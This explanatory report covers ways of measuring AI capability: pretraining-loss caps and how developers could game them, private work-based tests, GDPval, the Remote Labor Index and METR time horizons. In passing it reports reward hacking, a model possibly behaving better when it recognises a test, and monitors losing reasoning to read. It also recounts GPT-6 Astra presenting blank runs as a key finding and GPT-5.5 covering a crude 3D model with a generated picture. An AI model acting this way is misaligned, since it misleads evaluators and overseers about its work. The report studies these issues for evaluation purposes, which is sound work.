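One limitation is that pretraining loss doesn't measure anything a model learns in reinforcement learning. The scores of OpenAI's older models on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, show how much that can be. All the figures are in 机器之心's account.

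| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but are 15.5 points apart. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is 12 points stronger. The change in OpenAI's tokens cannot explain this, because all four models came with or after that change. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on their own loss scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279, but their AECI scores are 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

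Loss tracks capability better among models from the same developer and period. Anthropic's curve ends with Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and three unreleased models, all from August to November 2026. Ranking these five by loss gives the same order as ranking them by AECI, except that two models switch places. The November model has both the lowest loss, 0.225, and the highest AECI, 186.3, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2. Pachocki's case for using loss as an early warning therefore holds within a laboratory whose later training changes little, but it is weakest when a new training method arrives. Even now, the relationship between loss and capability is unsteady, as METR found no acceleration in the capability index comparable to the one in OpenAI's loss.

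The second drawback is that developers could easily make loss look worse than it should. Customers do not pay for low loss, so reporting a worse figure does a company almost no harm, whereas a lower capability score means that either the product is worse or the developer is lying. If a developer blended 3% random noise into a model's predictions, loss would rise by about 0.03, enough to hide the difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and the newer internal model. The noise would never change the model's top-ranked token, and an engineer could remove it in a minute.

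Developers who did that would soon be caught, but Kaplan describes choices that an auditor would find harder to call cheating. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, which reduces loss. They could lower it less and use reinforcement learning to make up the difference. They could also train with extra objectives, or with methods that do not predict one token after another. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and train the model further to see whether its loss drops suspiciously fast. They still favour a limit on loss, judged by a third party, because they expect others to notice crude gaming and improve the standard. Davidmanheim thinks loss is harder to game than most of the alternatives, except through deliberate sabotage.

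Kaplan's third concern is that laboratories under such a limit could take a smaller pretrained model and apply much heavier reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to pursue high scores by bad means. Kaplan's evidence comes from an automated audit of four models that entered later training together. The average misbehaviour score fell as the pretrained model got stronger: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

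This is much weaker evidence than the pairs in the table. It covers four models from one company, and Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognising that it was being tested, so it may have behaved well for that reason. Kaplan concedes that lower loss also brings a risk. OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research.

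### How much progress a cap would leave

The table shows that models can improve at constant loss, but four models are too few to estimate how fast. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated the rate from 19 open-weight reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured each pretrained model's loss on text newer than its training data, then fitted a linear formula that predicts the finished model's ECI from that loss and its release date. The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in ECI, and its date term gives the yearly rise in ECI among models with the same loss.

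At fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same era, so progress at fixed loss was 52% as fast (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the same held at the leading laboratories, a cap on loss would at most halve the pace of progress. After a year, the best model would score 6.4 points lower than without the cap, putting it about six months behind.

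Ivanov is unsure whether the result transfers to closed models, and there are reasons to doubt it. Developers of open models can train on answers from stronger closed models, while the leaders have no stronger models to learn from. Developers of open models may also tune more heavily to benchmarks. If such tuning added 2 points a year to both trends, the true ratio would be 43%. On the other hand, the 19 models were developed without a cap. Under a cap, laboratories would move people and compute into reinforcement learning, which could speed up progress at fixed loss. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If this is true, a cap would delay the ability that matters most but could not prevent it.

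### Why the numbers do not compare across laboratories

GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761 and Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237, yet their AECI scores are only 3 points apart. Kaplan points out in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) that each laboratory measures loss on its own text in its own units, so only the shapes of the two curves can be compared.

Loss per token is hard to compare across models partly because they use different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. Suppose two models read the same 400-character passage. Model A's tokenizer makes 100 tokens with an average loss of 0.9, and model B's makes 150 with an average of 0.6. B's average is a third lower, but the total loss is 90 for both, so they predict the passage equally well. Anthropic's tokenizer cuts words into more pieces than OpenAI's does, and Davidmanheim objects that a limit on loss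 per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than they are. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters corrects for this and gives 0.225 for both models in the example. Ivanov used a correction of this kind.

The choice of test text matters more. OpenAI tests on code, and newer models train on more code, so critics suspected that its curve exaggerates general progress. Ivanov's results ease this concern, because losses on code, web pages and miscellaneous text correlated strongly and gave nearly the same 52%. The agreement was sometimes weaker on individual collections of text, and two laboratories' training data may differ more than these averages suggest.

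Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily assemble a single text for all laboratories to use. If loss were counted per character, the values would be comparable in that a lower one would mean better prediction of that text. The comparison would still favour the models trained on the most similar material. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) found that models score higher on a benchmark when the word frequencies in their training data are closer to the benchmark's, and the same should hold for loss on a shared text. A wide mixture of texts would reduce the advantage. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *Paloma*, built one from 546 kinds of English and code, which also lets an evaluator see where a model predicts well or poorly.

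The text would have to stay secret and be newer than every model's training data, or a laboratory could lower its model's loss by having it memorise the text. It should also contain nothing written by a candidate model, since a model is likely to predict its own phrasing well. Even then, GPT-4o and o1 would get the same score whatever the text, because pretraining loss is measured before reinforcement learning starts. The test also requires access to the pretrained model and its token probabilities, which companies rarely give to outsiders, so a buyer could not run it.

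## Building a private test from real work

A buyer can test a model on some of last month's work, even without being able to measure its pretraining loss. Developers are unlikely to have trained on tasks from the buyer's own files, and the results show how well the model does the work the buyer wants done. Public benchmarks rarely offer either advantage. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) note in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmark makers often aim to separate new models from old ones rather than compare models with people, and that they tend to choose tasks that are easy to grade.

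Scores on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of office work, show the value of unpublished tasks. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) released 220 of the benchmark's 1,320 tasks. Mercor, a company that recruits experts to write tests and training data for AI developers, later extended the benchmark with held-out tasks and scored models on both versions.

| Model | Original published tasks | Mercor's extended version | Drop in points |
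|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

A buyer who relied on the published tasks would have ranked Fable 5 last of the five, yet it comes first on the extended version. Harder tasks would lower every score, but they would not easily explain why Fable 5's score fell about half as much as the others'. The other four may have gained from training on the published tasks or similar ones, though a different mix of work could have the same effect. Mercor also has a commercial interest in showing that public tasks have become unreliable.

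### Choosing the tasks and writing the instructions

Epoch AI describes the basic idea as picking tasks people do regularly, seeing how well AI does them, and repeating the check over time. The legal department from the earlier example can draw contracts at random from its files. In a job with no such files, staff could log every task and its duration for a month, and the evaluator could sample the log at random.

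Any rule for excluding tasks limits what the result applies to. The Remote Labor Index, a test from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses projects that freelancers completed for paying clients. Brand and Burnham (2026) explain in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the index includes only projects whose results graders could judge by eye or ear, so it leans towards animation, design and other multimedia work. OpenAI instead used economic statistics to choose nine large sectors of the American economy and the mostly digital occupations that earn the most in each, then had professionals write tasks based on their own work. This covers a broader range of work, but tasks written for a test can be tidier than those clients paid for.

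The instructions should contain what a new colleague would get. If they leave out too much context, models have to guess what the company wants, but if they include too much, the person writing them has already done part of the job. Patwardhan and colleagues put everything relevant into the prompt, and found in a separate experiment that models did worse with less context. Finding the relevant information is often part of the task in real offices, so APEX-Agents, Mercor's test of banking, consulting and legal work, adds irrelevant files and half-finished projects.

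The legal department could try its instructions on a lawyer from another team. If the lawyer has to ask which version of the standard terms applies, the department should add the answer to the instructions, or to the files if looking it up is part of the job. The department may also have to remove personal data before sending contracts to an outside company. Replacing each name with its own invented name, used consistently throughout the contract, alters the task less than blacking it out, because the model still has to keep track of who owes what to whom.

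### Setting the standard and choosing graders

Graders should agree on a rubric, a list of what a good result must contain, before they see any output. Someone who has just read a fluent but incomplete review may decide that the missing part was optional. The rubric should mark which items are essential, and the department should test it on reviews people wrote last year. If reviews that senior lawyers accepted fail, the rubric is stricter than the job requires.

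The standard also needs a rule for when a model refuses a task. GPT-6.2 Astra leads GDPx with 19.3% and Fable 5.2 follows with 16.4%, but Kan and colleagues report that safety filters lowered both scores by blocking some tasks in cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment. They therefore publish a second ranking without those fields and consider either ranking defensible. A buyer should count a refusal as a failure, because the work remains undone. An evaluator measuring capability should report refusals separately.

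Grading with a program costs the least and works well when the answer is a number or code that must run. Most office work needs an expert grader. For GDPval, professionals in the relevant occupation compared a model's output with a human professional's without being told which was which, and each comparison took over an hour on average. OpenAI collected three outputs per task and had three people grade each one. Across the 220 tasks, that makes 1,980 comparisons per model, or about a year's work for one person. Graders agreed with one another 71% of the time, so one expert's verdict on a single task is weak evidence.

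Another model can grade much faster. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, only 5 points less than the experts agreed among themselves. But a grader that works on older models may fail on newer ones, as Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows. The centre built an AI judge that opened files in the proper applications and decided whether a client would accept the work. It adjusted the judge until its pass rate on four older systems matched the human graders' 3.3%. On two newer models the judge was far too generous:

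| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

One of GPT-5.5's projects helps explain why. The client wanted a 3D model of a bathroom and realistic pictures made from it. GPT-5.5 produced a crude 3D model and used an image generator to make an attractive picture. To catch this, a grader has to open the 3D file and inspect the shapes, and current AI models are weak at operating 3D software. The AI judge still ranked the models it graded in nearly the right order, so it could help compare models but not decide whether one meets a fixed pass mark.

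Experts should therefore recheck a sample for every new model. Suppose an AI grader passes 88% of model N's 400 contract reviews. Two lawyers regrade a random 100 of them and pass 80, while the AI grader had passed 89. Subtracting this 9-point difference from 88% gives a corrected estimate of 79%. The department needs a separate correction for the reference model R, since the AI grader may overrate one model more than the other.

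### The human baseline and the seal

Old work often comes with a human baseline. The Remote Labor Index paid freelancers an average of $41 for an earlier project and its finished result, for which the original clients had paid about $600. The legal department likewise has last year's reviews by its own lawyers. It should mix these with the models' reviews and have the graders mark them all without knowing who wrote which. If only 88% of the lawyers' reviews pass, a pass mark of 95% is higher than the department's lawyers achieve now.

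Graders may still be able to tell who wrote a review after the name is removed. Patwardhan and colleagues suspect that graders could sometimes recognise a model by its style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. The department could put every review into one template, unless it also wants to judge layout.

The owner should store the finished set where no AI tool can read it, including any assistant that searches the company's documents, and keep a list of everyone who has seen it. Each file should contain a marker string like those used in public benchmarks.

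The owner also needs to plan the replacement. The legal department gets enough new contracts to draw a fresh batch every six months, and many of them will be newer than the models' training data. To compare one batch with the next, the department should run R on both. If R passes 85% of the old batch and 80% of the new one, the new contracts are probably harder, and a similar drop for N would not be evidence that N got worse.

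### Epoch AI's test on its own staff's work

Epoch AI has followed much of this procedure using its own staff's work. In February, researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents some of Ho's regular tasks, and they failed all of them. Epoch then expanded the experiment. In its newsletter, Mantell and Stewart describe the run published in October 2026. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model got roughly the context a new hire would get, along with its own workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

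Epoch scored the results against the criteria it would apply to an employee's work, and a score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average scores, at 65%. Hong and colleagues still consider this a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of the outputs if an employee had submitted it. A score of 65% also doesn't mean that models are two-thirds of the way to doing the job, since the criteria they met may have been the easy ones.

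The closed models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, while open-weight models struggled even with that. The models showed weaknesses in judgement on open-ended work. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these blanks as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a chart too crowded to read easily, where Epoch's designer had made a simple one.

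In November Hong tested six models on Epoch's work. Again none met the employee standard, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the leaders of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

If a model fails all 11 of 11 randomly chosen tasks, its true success rate on such tasks could still be as high as 24% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval). The tie in October is weak evidence against the 99% probability, from Epoch's own index, that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Fable 5.1, because eleven tasks would detect only a large difference.

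Epoch's choice of tasks also affects the trend. It removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch partly automates that step in its daily work. If that task had been included at full marks and all tasks weighted equally, the leaders' average would have been about 68% instead of 65%. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models can do well, its average will cover only the work that AI can't yet do, and could stay flat for years even as staff hand more tasks over to AI. Reporting the number of tasks handed over alongside the average would show that progress.

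### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Two larger tests also measure models against professional work.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 from 44 occupations | 240 projects from 23 freelance fields |
| Published | 220 | 10 |
| Origin | Professionals wrote them, based on their own work | Freelancers had completed them for clients |
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | Animations, 3D models, designs, web apps |
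| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| What graders decide | Whether the model's output is better than the professional's, as good or worse | Whether a reasonable client would find the AI's work at least as good as the professional's |
| Best early score | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% |
| Best recent score | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) | 15.8% (Fable 5) |

The 74% for GPT-5.2 Pro consists of 60% wins and 14% ties. Mercor's newer figure of 86.0% for Grok 4.6 on the published tasks may not be comparable, because its grading may differ from OpenAI's.

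The best system on the Remote Labor Index went from 6 acceptable projects to 38, partly because test conditions improved. Brand and Burnham report that the first models had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. Current models get up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent criticises the work until it approves the result or the budget runs out. Comparing Fable 5 with Opus 4.8, which scored 8.3%, is fairer because both had these advantages.

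The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per token. If every Fable 5 project used the full budget, each acceptable project would cost about $950, more than the clients had paid on average. The actual cost is lower because most projects finished within the budget.

Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* values all 240 projects at more than $140,000 in total. A few large projects account for much of that total. According to Scale AI, the median project took a freelancer about 11.5 hours and was worth $200, both far below the means.

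### Preferred to an expert's work, or acceptable to a client

In February 2026 the best models scored 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. Much of this gap comes from the tasks, since models were weaker at multimedia than at text and the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects were four times as long as GDPval's tasks. Brand and Burnham also suspected that the set-up limited the models' performance. The two standards are similar in that both ask graders to compare the AI's work with a professional's, but graders who adopt a client's point of view can reach a different verdict on the same work.

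Suppose a model writes a market report that is clearer and better laid out than an expert's but has one wrong figure. A grader comparing the two may well prefer the model's report, but a client about to set prices with that figure has to reject it. Appearance mattered on GDPval, where Claude Opus 4.1 came first and stood out for its formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. A prompt that mainly told GPT-5 to check its files for errors and bad formatting raised its win rate by 5 points.

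Acceptance is hard to reach because every essential part has to be right. If a job has ten essential parts and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently, it gets the whole job right only 35% of the time. With twenty parts, that falls to 12%. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes an extreme case, Artificial Analysis's AA-Briefcase. Its 91 tasks come from projects that would take weeks, with the information scattered over thousands of emails, chat messages and transcripts. Fable 5 met a larger share of the criteria than any other model but met all of them on only 3% of the tasks.

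A preference test can also be the stricter of the two, because a usable report still loses if the expert's is better. So a 74% win-or-tie rate doesn't mean that 74% of the outputs were usable or that the other 26% were useless.

The target should be below 100%. If two equally good professionals did the same tasks and graders called 14% of the comparisons a tie, each would win half of the rest, giving each a win-or-tie rate of 57%. GPT-5.2 Pro had already exceeded that rate against professionals on GDPval's tasks. To set a similar target for the Remote Labor Index, we would need to know how often a second freelancer would match the first. Its makers would have to commission some of the projects again to measure this.

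The legal department's strict pass mark tests whether work is acceptable, which suits the department's purpose. An evaluator testing the label "as good as an expert" should use the preference test and report the parity rate next to the score.

### Measuring what people achieve with a model

In all these tests the model works alone, but a model that often fails alone can still save a person time. Suppose the person has the model try first, checks the result, and does the whole task by hand if it isn't good enough. Checking takes *r* hours, the task takes *T* hours by hand, and the model succeeds with probability *p*. The expected time is *r* + (1 − *p*)*T*, which is less than *T* whenever *p* is greater than *r*/*T*. For a seven-hour task that takes an hour to check, the model needs to succeed more than one time in seven. This assumes the person notices the failures and loses no time waiting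 for the model.

An uplift test measures such gains by giving people a model and recording what they accomplish. The laboratory trials of biological procedures described earlier compared people who had a model with people who did not. That design gets harder to run as people come to depend on AI. METR used it to study software developers, and METR (2026) found that those who expected the most from AI had become less willing to take part, so the study was probably missing the most enthusiastic users. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour likely made this worse. Some developers also said they attempted different kinds of task once they had AI agents, so the tasks done with and without AI were no longer comparable.

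METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids most of these problems. Every participant tried to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly assigned each of them Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the level the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. AI enthusiasts had less reason to stay away because everyone had a capable model, and nobody could pick a task that suited AI because the task was fixed.

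The result compares two models, so it doesn't show how much either one helps a person compared with working without AI. It also covers only one machine-learning engineering task, and the ratio could differ at other performance levels. METR published the pilot as a research note, which gets less review than its main research.

People differ so much in speed that small uplift tests give wide confidence intervals. If a test has ten people per group, and individual times typically vary by a factor of 1.8 around the group's average, a measured speed-up of 1.8 has a 95% interval from barely above 1 to about 3. Buyers can reduce the effect of this variation by having each person use both models, on different tasks and in random order. The legal department could have every lawyer review some contracts with N and others with R, and count the correct reviews per hour.

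### Trusting a test that outsiders cannot see

Keeping a test private protects it but also keeps outsiders from finding its mistakes, as the large number of errors in FrontierMath showed. Publishing a few tasks helps, but when Brand and Burnham used ten published projects to work out why the freelance projects took so long, they still had to guess at much of the explanation. OpenAI published a sixth of GDPval's tasks, which lets outsiders study them closely but also lets developers train on them.

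Owners of a private test can publish the selection rule, the rubric's general form, the graders' rate of agreement and the human baseline results without exposing the live tasks. Before the first run, they can also publish a cryptographic hash of the files, a short code that would change if anyone altered a task. When they retire and release the set, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that these were the tasks used to test the models.

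METR uses a related form of disclosure when the secrets belong to the developer. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still can't check the conclusions, but they know where they are relying on METR's word. For its test of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) also disclosed that it worked unpaid, had ten business days of access, and let Anthropic review and edit METR's draft summary.

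Tasks can also leak during the test itself, because testing a closed model means sending them to the developer's servers. Business contracts usually forbid training on customers' data, and some customers can arrange for the developer not to store it, but customers still have to trust the developer to comply. An open-weight model can run on the tester's own machines, without sending the tasks to the developer. The organisers of the ARC-AGI puzzles use a "semi-private" set of hidden tasks for models on companies' servers and a fully private set for entries that run without an internet connection. A smaller organisation can similarly hold back, say, a quarter of its tasks and use them only when a decision justifies the risk of exposing them. If a model does much better on the main set than on these reserved tasks, the main set has probably leaked.

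Handing the set to a third party protects it from the buyer's and the developer's bias only if the third party is independent of both. The dispute over FrontierMath, a benchmark Epoch AI introduced in November 2024, shows how this can go wrong. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch did not disclose until then that OpenAI had funded the work. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, which some of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known, and it had promised only verbally not to train on them.

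Epoch admitted that it should have been more open, and it kept some problems from OpenAI as a check. The following April, the released version of o3 scored about 10% on Epoch's test. OpenAI's test had used more computing power, and both the model and the set of problems had since changed, so this result does not prove that OpenAI misused its access. But nobody outside the two organisations could rule out misuse. A custody agreement should therefore be in writing and public from the start, and should name who paid for the tasks, who has seen which of them, and who may withhold a result.

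Other test owners also have an interest in the result. Epoch's staff helped set the standard for a test of whether AI could replace them, which gives them a reason to be strict. Mixing in human work and hiding who produced each piece would reveal such a bias, because the human work would fail too. But an interest doesn't always distort the result. OpenAI built GDPval and reported that a Claude model, made by its competitor Anthropic, came first.

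Private test sets are often small because experts are expensive, so many can detect only large differences between models. They also cover only one employer's work, which is why Hong and Burnham claim only that current models can't replace workers "at least not at Epoch". A law firm could reuse Epoch's method, and might expect models to do better on its well-defined tasks than on its open-ended ones, but it would have to collect its own scores. Covering one employer's work isn't a drawback for the legal department's decision between N and R, because the department only needs to know how the models handle its own contracts.

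## Using human working time as the measure of difficulty

A pass rate on one company's contracts means little to anyone whose contracts are longer or simpler. METR's time horizon avoids this problem by measuring difficulty in a unit everyone knows, the time a skilled person needs to do the task. An evaluator can then replace a loose label with a task length and a success rate, as in "completes day-long software tasks half the time".

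### From timing people to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 automatically scored tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as choosing which of four files probably contains a password, take a person a few seconds. Writing a script to convert data between formats takes about an hour, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours.

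METR first measures how long people take to complete each task. Contractors with relevant skills attempt it, generally with the same instructions and tools as the model, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three contractors finish a task in 2, 4 and 8 hours and a fourth gives up, METR leaves out the fourth and sets the task's length at 4 hours, the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8. An ordinary average would be 4.7 hours because the slowest time would raise it more.

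The model then attempts every task six times, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of results and methods. METR fits a logistic curve that relates the model's chance of success, *p*, to the human time, *t*:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

The left side is the log-odds of success, which are zero when *p* is 50%. On the right, α reflects the model's ability, and β is the amount by which the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. The right side equals zero at a task length of 2^(α/β), which is the 50% time horizon.

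Suppose a model succeeds in 86% of its runs on one-hour tasks, 65% on four-hour tasks and 35% on 16-hour tasks. The log-odds are about 1.8, 0.6 and −0.6, so they fall by 1.2 each time the task length quadruples, or 0.6 per doubling. With time in hours, α is 1.8, β is 0.6, and the horizon is 2^(1.8/0.6) = 2³ = 8 hours. Real results are more scattered, so METR fits the curve that matches them best.

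The same curve gives the task length for any other success rate:

| Required success rate | Longest task for this model |
|---|---|
| 50% | 8 hours |
| 80% | 1 hour 37 minutes |
| 90% | 38 minutes |
| 99% | 2.4 minutes |

The 80% horizon here is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, the same ratio Kwa and colleagues found for real models. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result. The last row is only an extrapolation.

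### What a "day-long" tier asserts

To make "day-long" testable, an evaluator could require a 50% horizon of at least eight hours on a stated version of METR's tasks. The version matters because a model's estimated horizon can change with the tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a larger set of 228 tasks, with corrections to 53 of the old ones. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 minutes on the old set to 214 on the new one, so the model would have met a three-hour requirement only on the new set.

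A model that succeeds at eight-hour tasks half the time may still consistently succeed at some of them and consistently fail at others. On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, which take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A buyer who reruns a failed task will therefore often get another failure.

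The eight hours are the time a person would need, not the time the model spends. METR finds that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete. A set of 1,000 separate one-hour problems still counts as one-hour work, because different people could solve them in parallel.

The tier compares the model with someone who has the right skills but is new to the project, such as a freelancer. A comparison with existing staff can give a very different result. When Kwa and colleagues tested people on real issues from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. At those ratios, a maintainer would finish an eight-hour contractor task in about 27 to 96 minutes.

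The tier applies only to the kind of work tested. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but the horizons differed greatly, and it expects them to span several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. An eight-hour horizon in software is therefore little evidence of the horizon in contract review. To measure the horizon for its own work, the legal department would have to time its lawyers on contracts of many lengths.

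### Running out of long tasks

To measure a horizon well, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than it. The January 2026 set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. With the extra tasks, the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But three weeks later, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the new set as nearly saturated. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who had by then joined METR, didn't take the 12-hour figure literally, partly because the human times for so many of the long tasks were guesses.

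The interval was so wide because a few lucky runs or faulty tasks can nearly double the estimated horizon. For example, if all 31 long tasks took exactly eight hours and β were again 0.6, a model that passed 22 of them would have a horizon of about 22 hours, while a model that passed 25 would have a horizon of about 42 hours.

In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The estimate was at least 16 hours, with an interval of about 8.5 to 55 hours. The model therefore met a threshold of one working day, but it was unclear whether it met a threshold of one working week (40 hours).

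Timing people on longer tasks, the obvious remedy, quickly becomes expensive. Two attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist time, whereas the more than 800 human attempts in the original study took 2,529 hours in total. Many attempts also fail. On HCAST, the source of most of the study's longer tasks, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts. At that success rate, and if failed attempts took as long as successful ones, getting two successful times per task would require about 6,200 hours. At the $150 an hour METR once paid software developers, wages alone would be about $930,000. Models would also keep improving while people worked on the tasks.

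### METR's November 2026 update

METR responded with a new set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used it to assess abilities that matter for AI research. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), the set includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the original set. Estimates cost much less than timing people, but they make the results less certain. If an estimator thinks a 20-hour task would take 40 hours, a model that can only just do it will look about twice as capable as it is.

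The trend continued on the new tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra had given only a one-in-five chance that the horizon would exceed roughly 40 hours by the end of 2026. At the new rate, task length grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the seven-month doubling time in the original study.

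The new doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, doesn't necessarily mean that progress sped up in 2026. METR's January data already gave doubling times of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The January update had shortened the 131-day figure from 165 days, mostly by changing the tasks.

Kinniment and colleagues ran their own robustness checks, and an outside reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, later examined what happens when the human times are wrong. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. A claim about the pace of progress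 is therefore safer than a claim that a model has reached the "week-long" tier.

The doubling time is stable because an error that multiplies every human time by the same factor also multiplies every horizon by that factor, so the growth rate doesn't change. An error that gets proportionally larger with task length would change it. ErnestScribbler could not test one possible source of such an error, which is that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are, and METR would have underestimated the growth. If estimators exaggerated the length of the longest tasks, METR would have overestimated the growth.

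### Work that needs judgment

For the update, METR also tested models on tasks that a program can't grade. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, which its researchers then scored. Newsroom America reports that they found none of the designs useful. On another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The second result is easier to interpret because it includes a comparison with people. The first is hard to judge without knowing how often METR's staff would find a new colleague's first design useful. Still, both results fit how developers train models. Reinforcement learning works well when a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or takes months to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Faisal notes the same gap in OpenAI's own data. In Hong's test of real work at Epoch AI,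 no model met the standard for an employee.

In earlier work, METR found that AI agents performed substantially worse when graders judged the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic score. A "week-long" label should therefore include the condition that a program can check the result. Otherwise, a buyer could assume that the model can do a week of planning or negotiation, which nobody has shown.

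### Clean tasks and messy work

The oldest criticism is that the tasks are unrealistic. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to using the chart to argue that AI will soon replace knowledge workers, because METR's tasks are much tidier than office work. It points out that no model had succeeded at more than 30% of the messiest half of the tasks, though this figure predates current models.

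METR accepts much of this. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether a task was novel or its environment changed while the agent worked. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner halves of the set. These results support the trend, but they don't support using the horizon to estimate what a model can do in an ordinary job.

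Naam (2026) tries to measure the gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the horizons Naam projects from METR's data are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam had to infer the METR-style horizons from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which adds uncertainty, but only an enormous error in that step could explain the whole difference.

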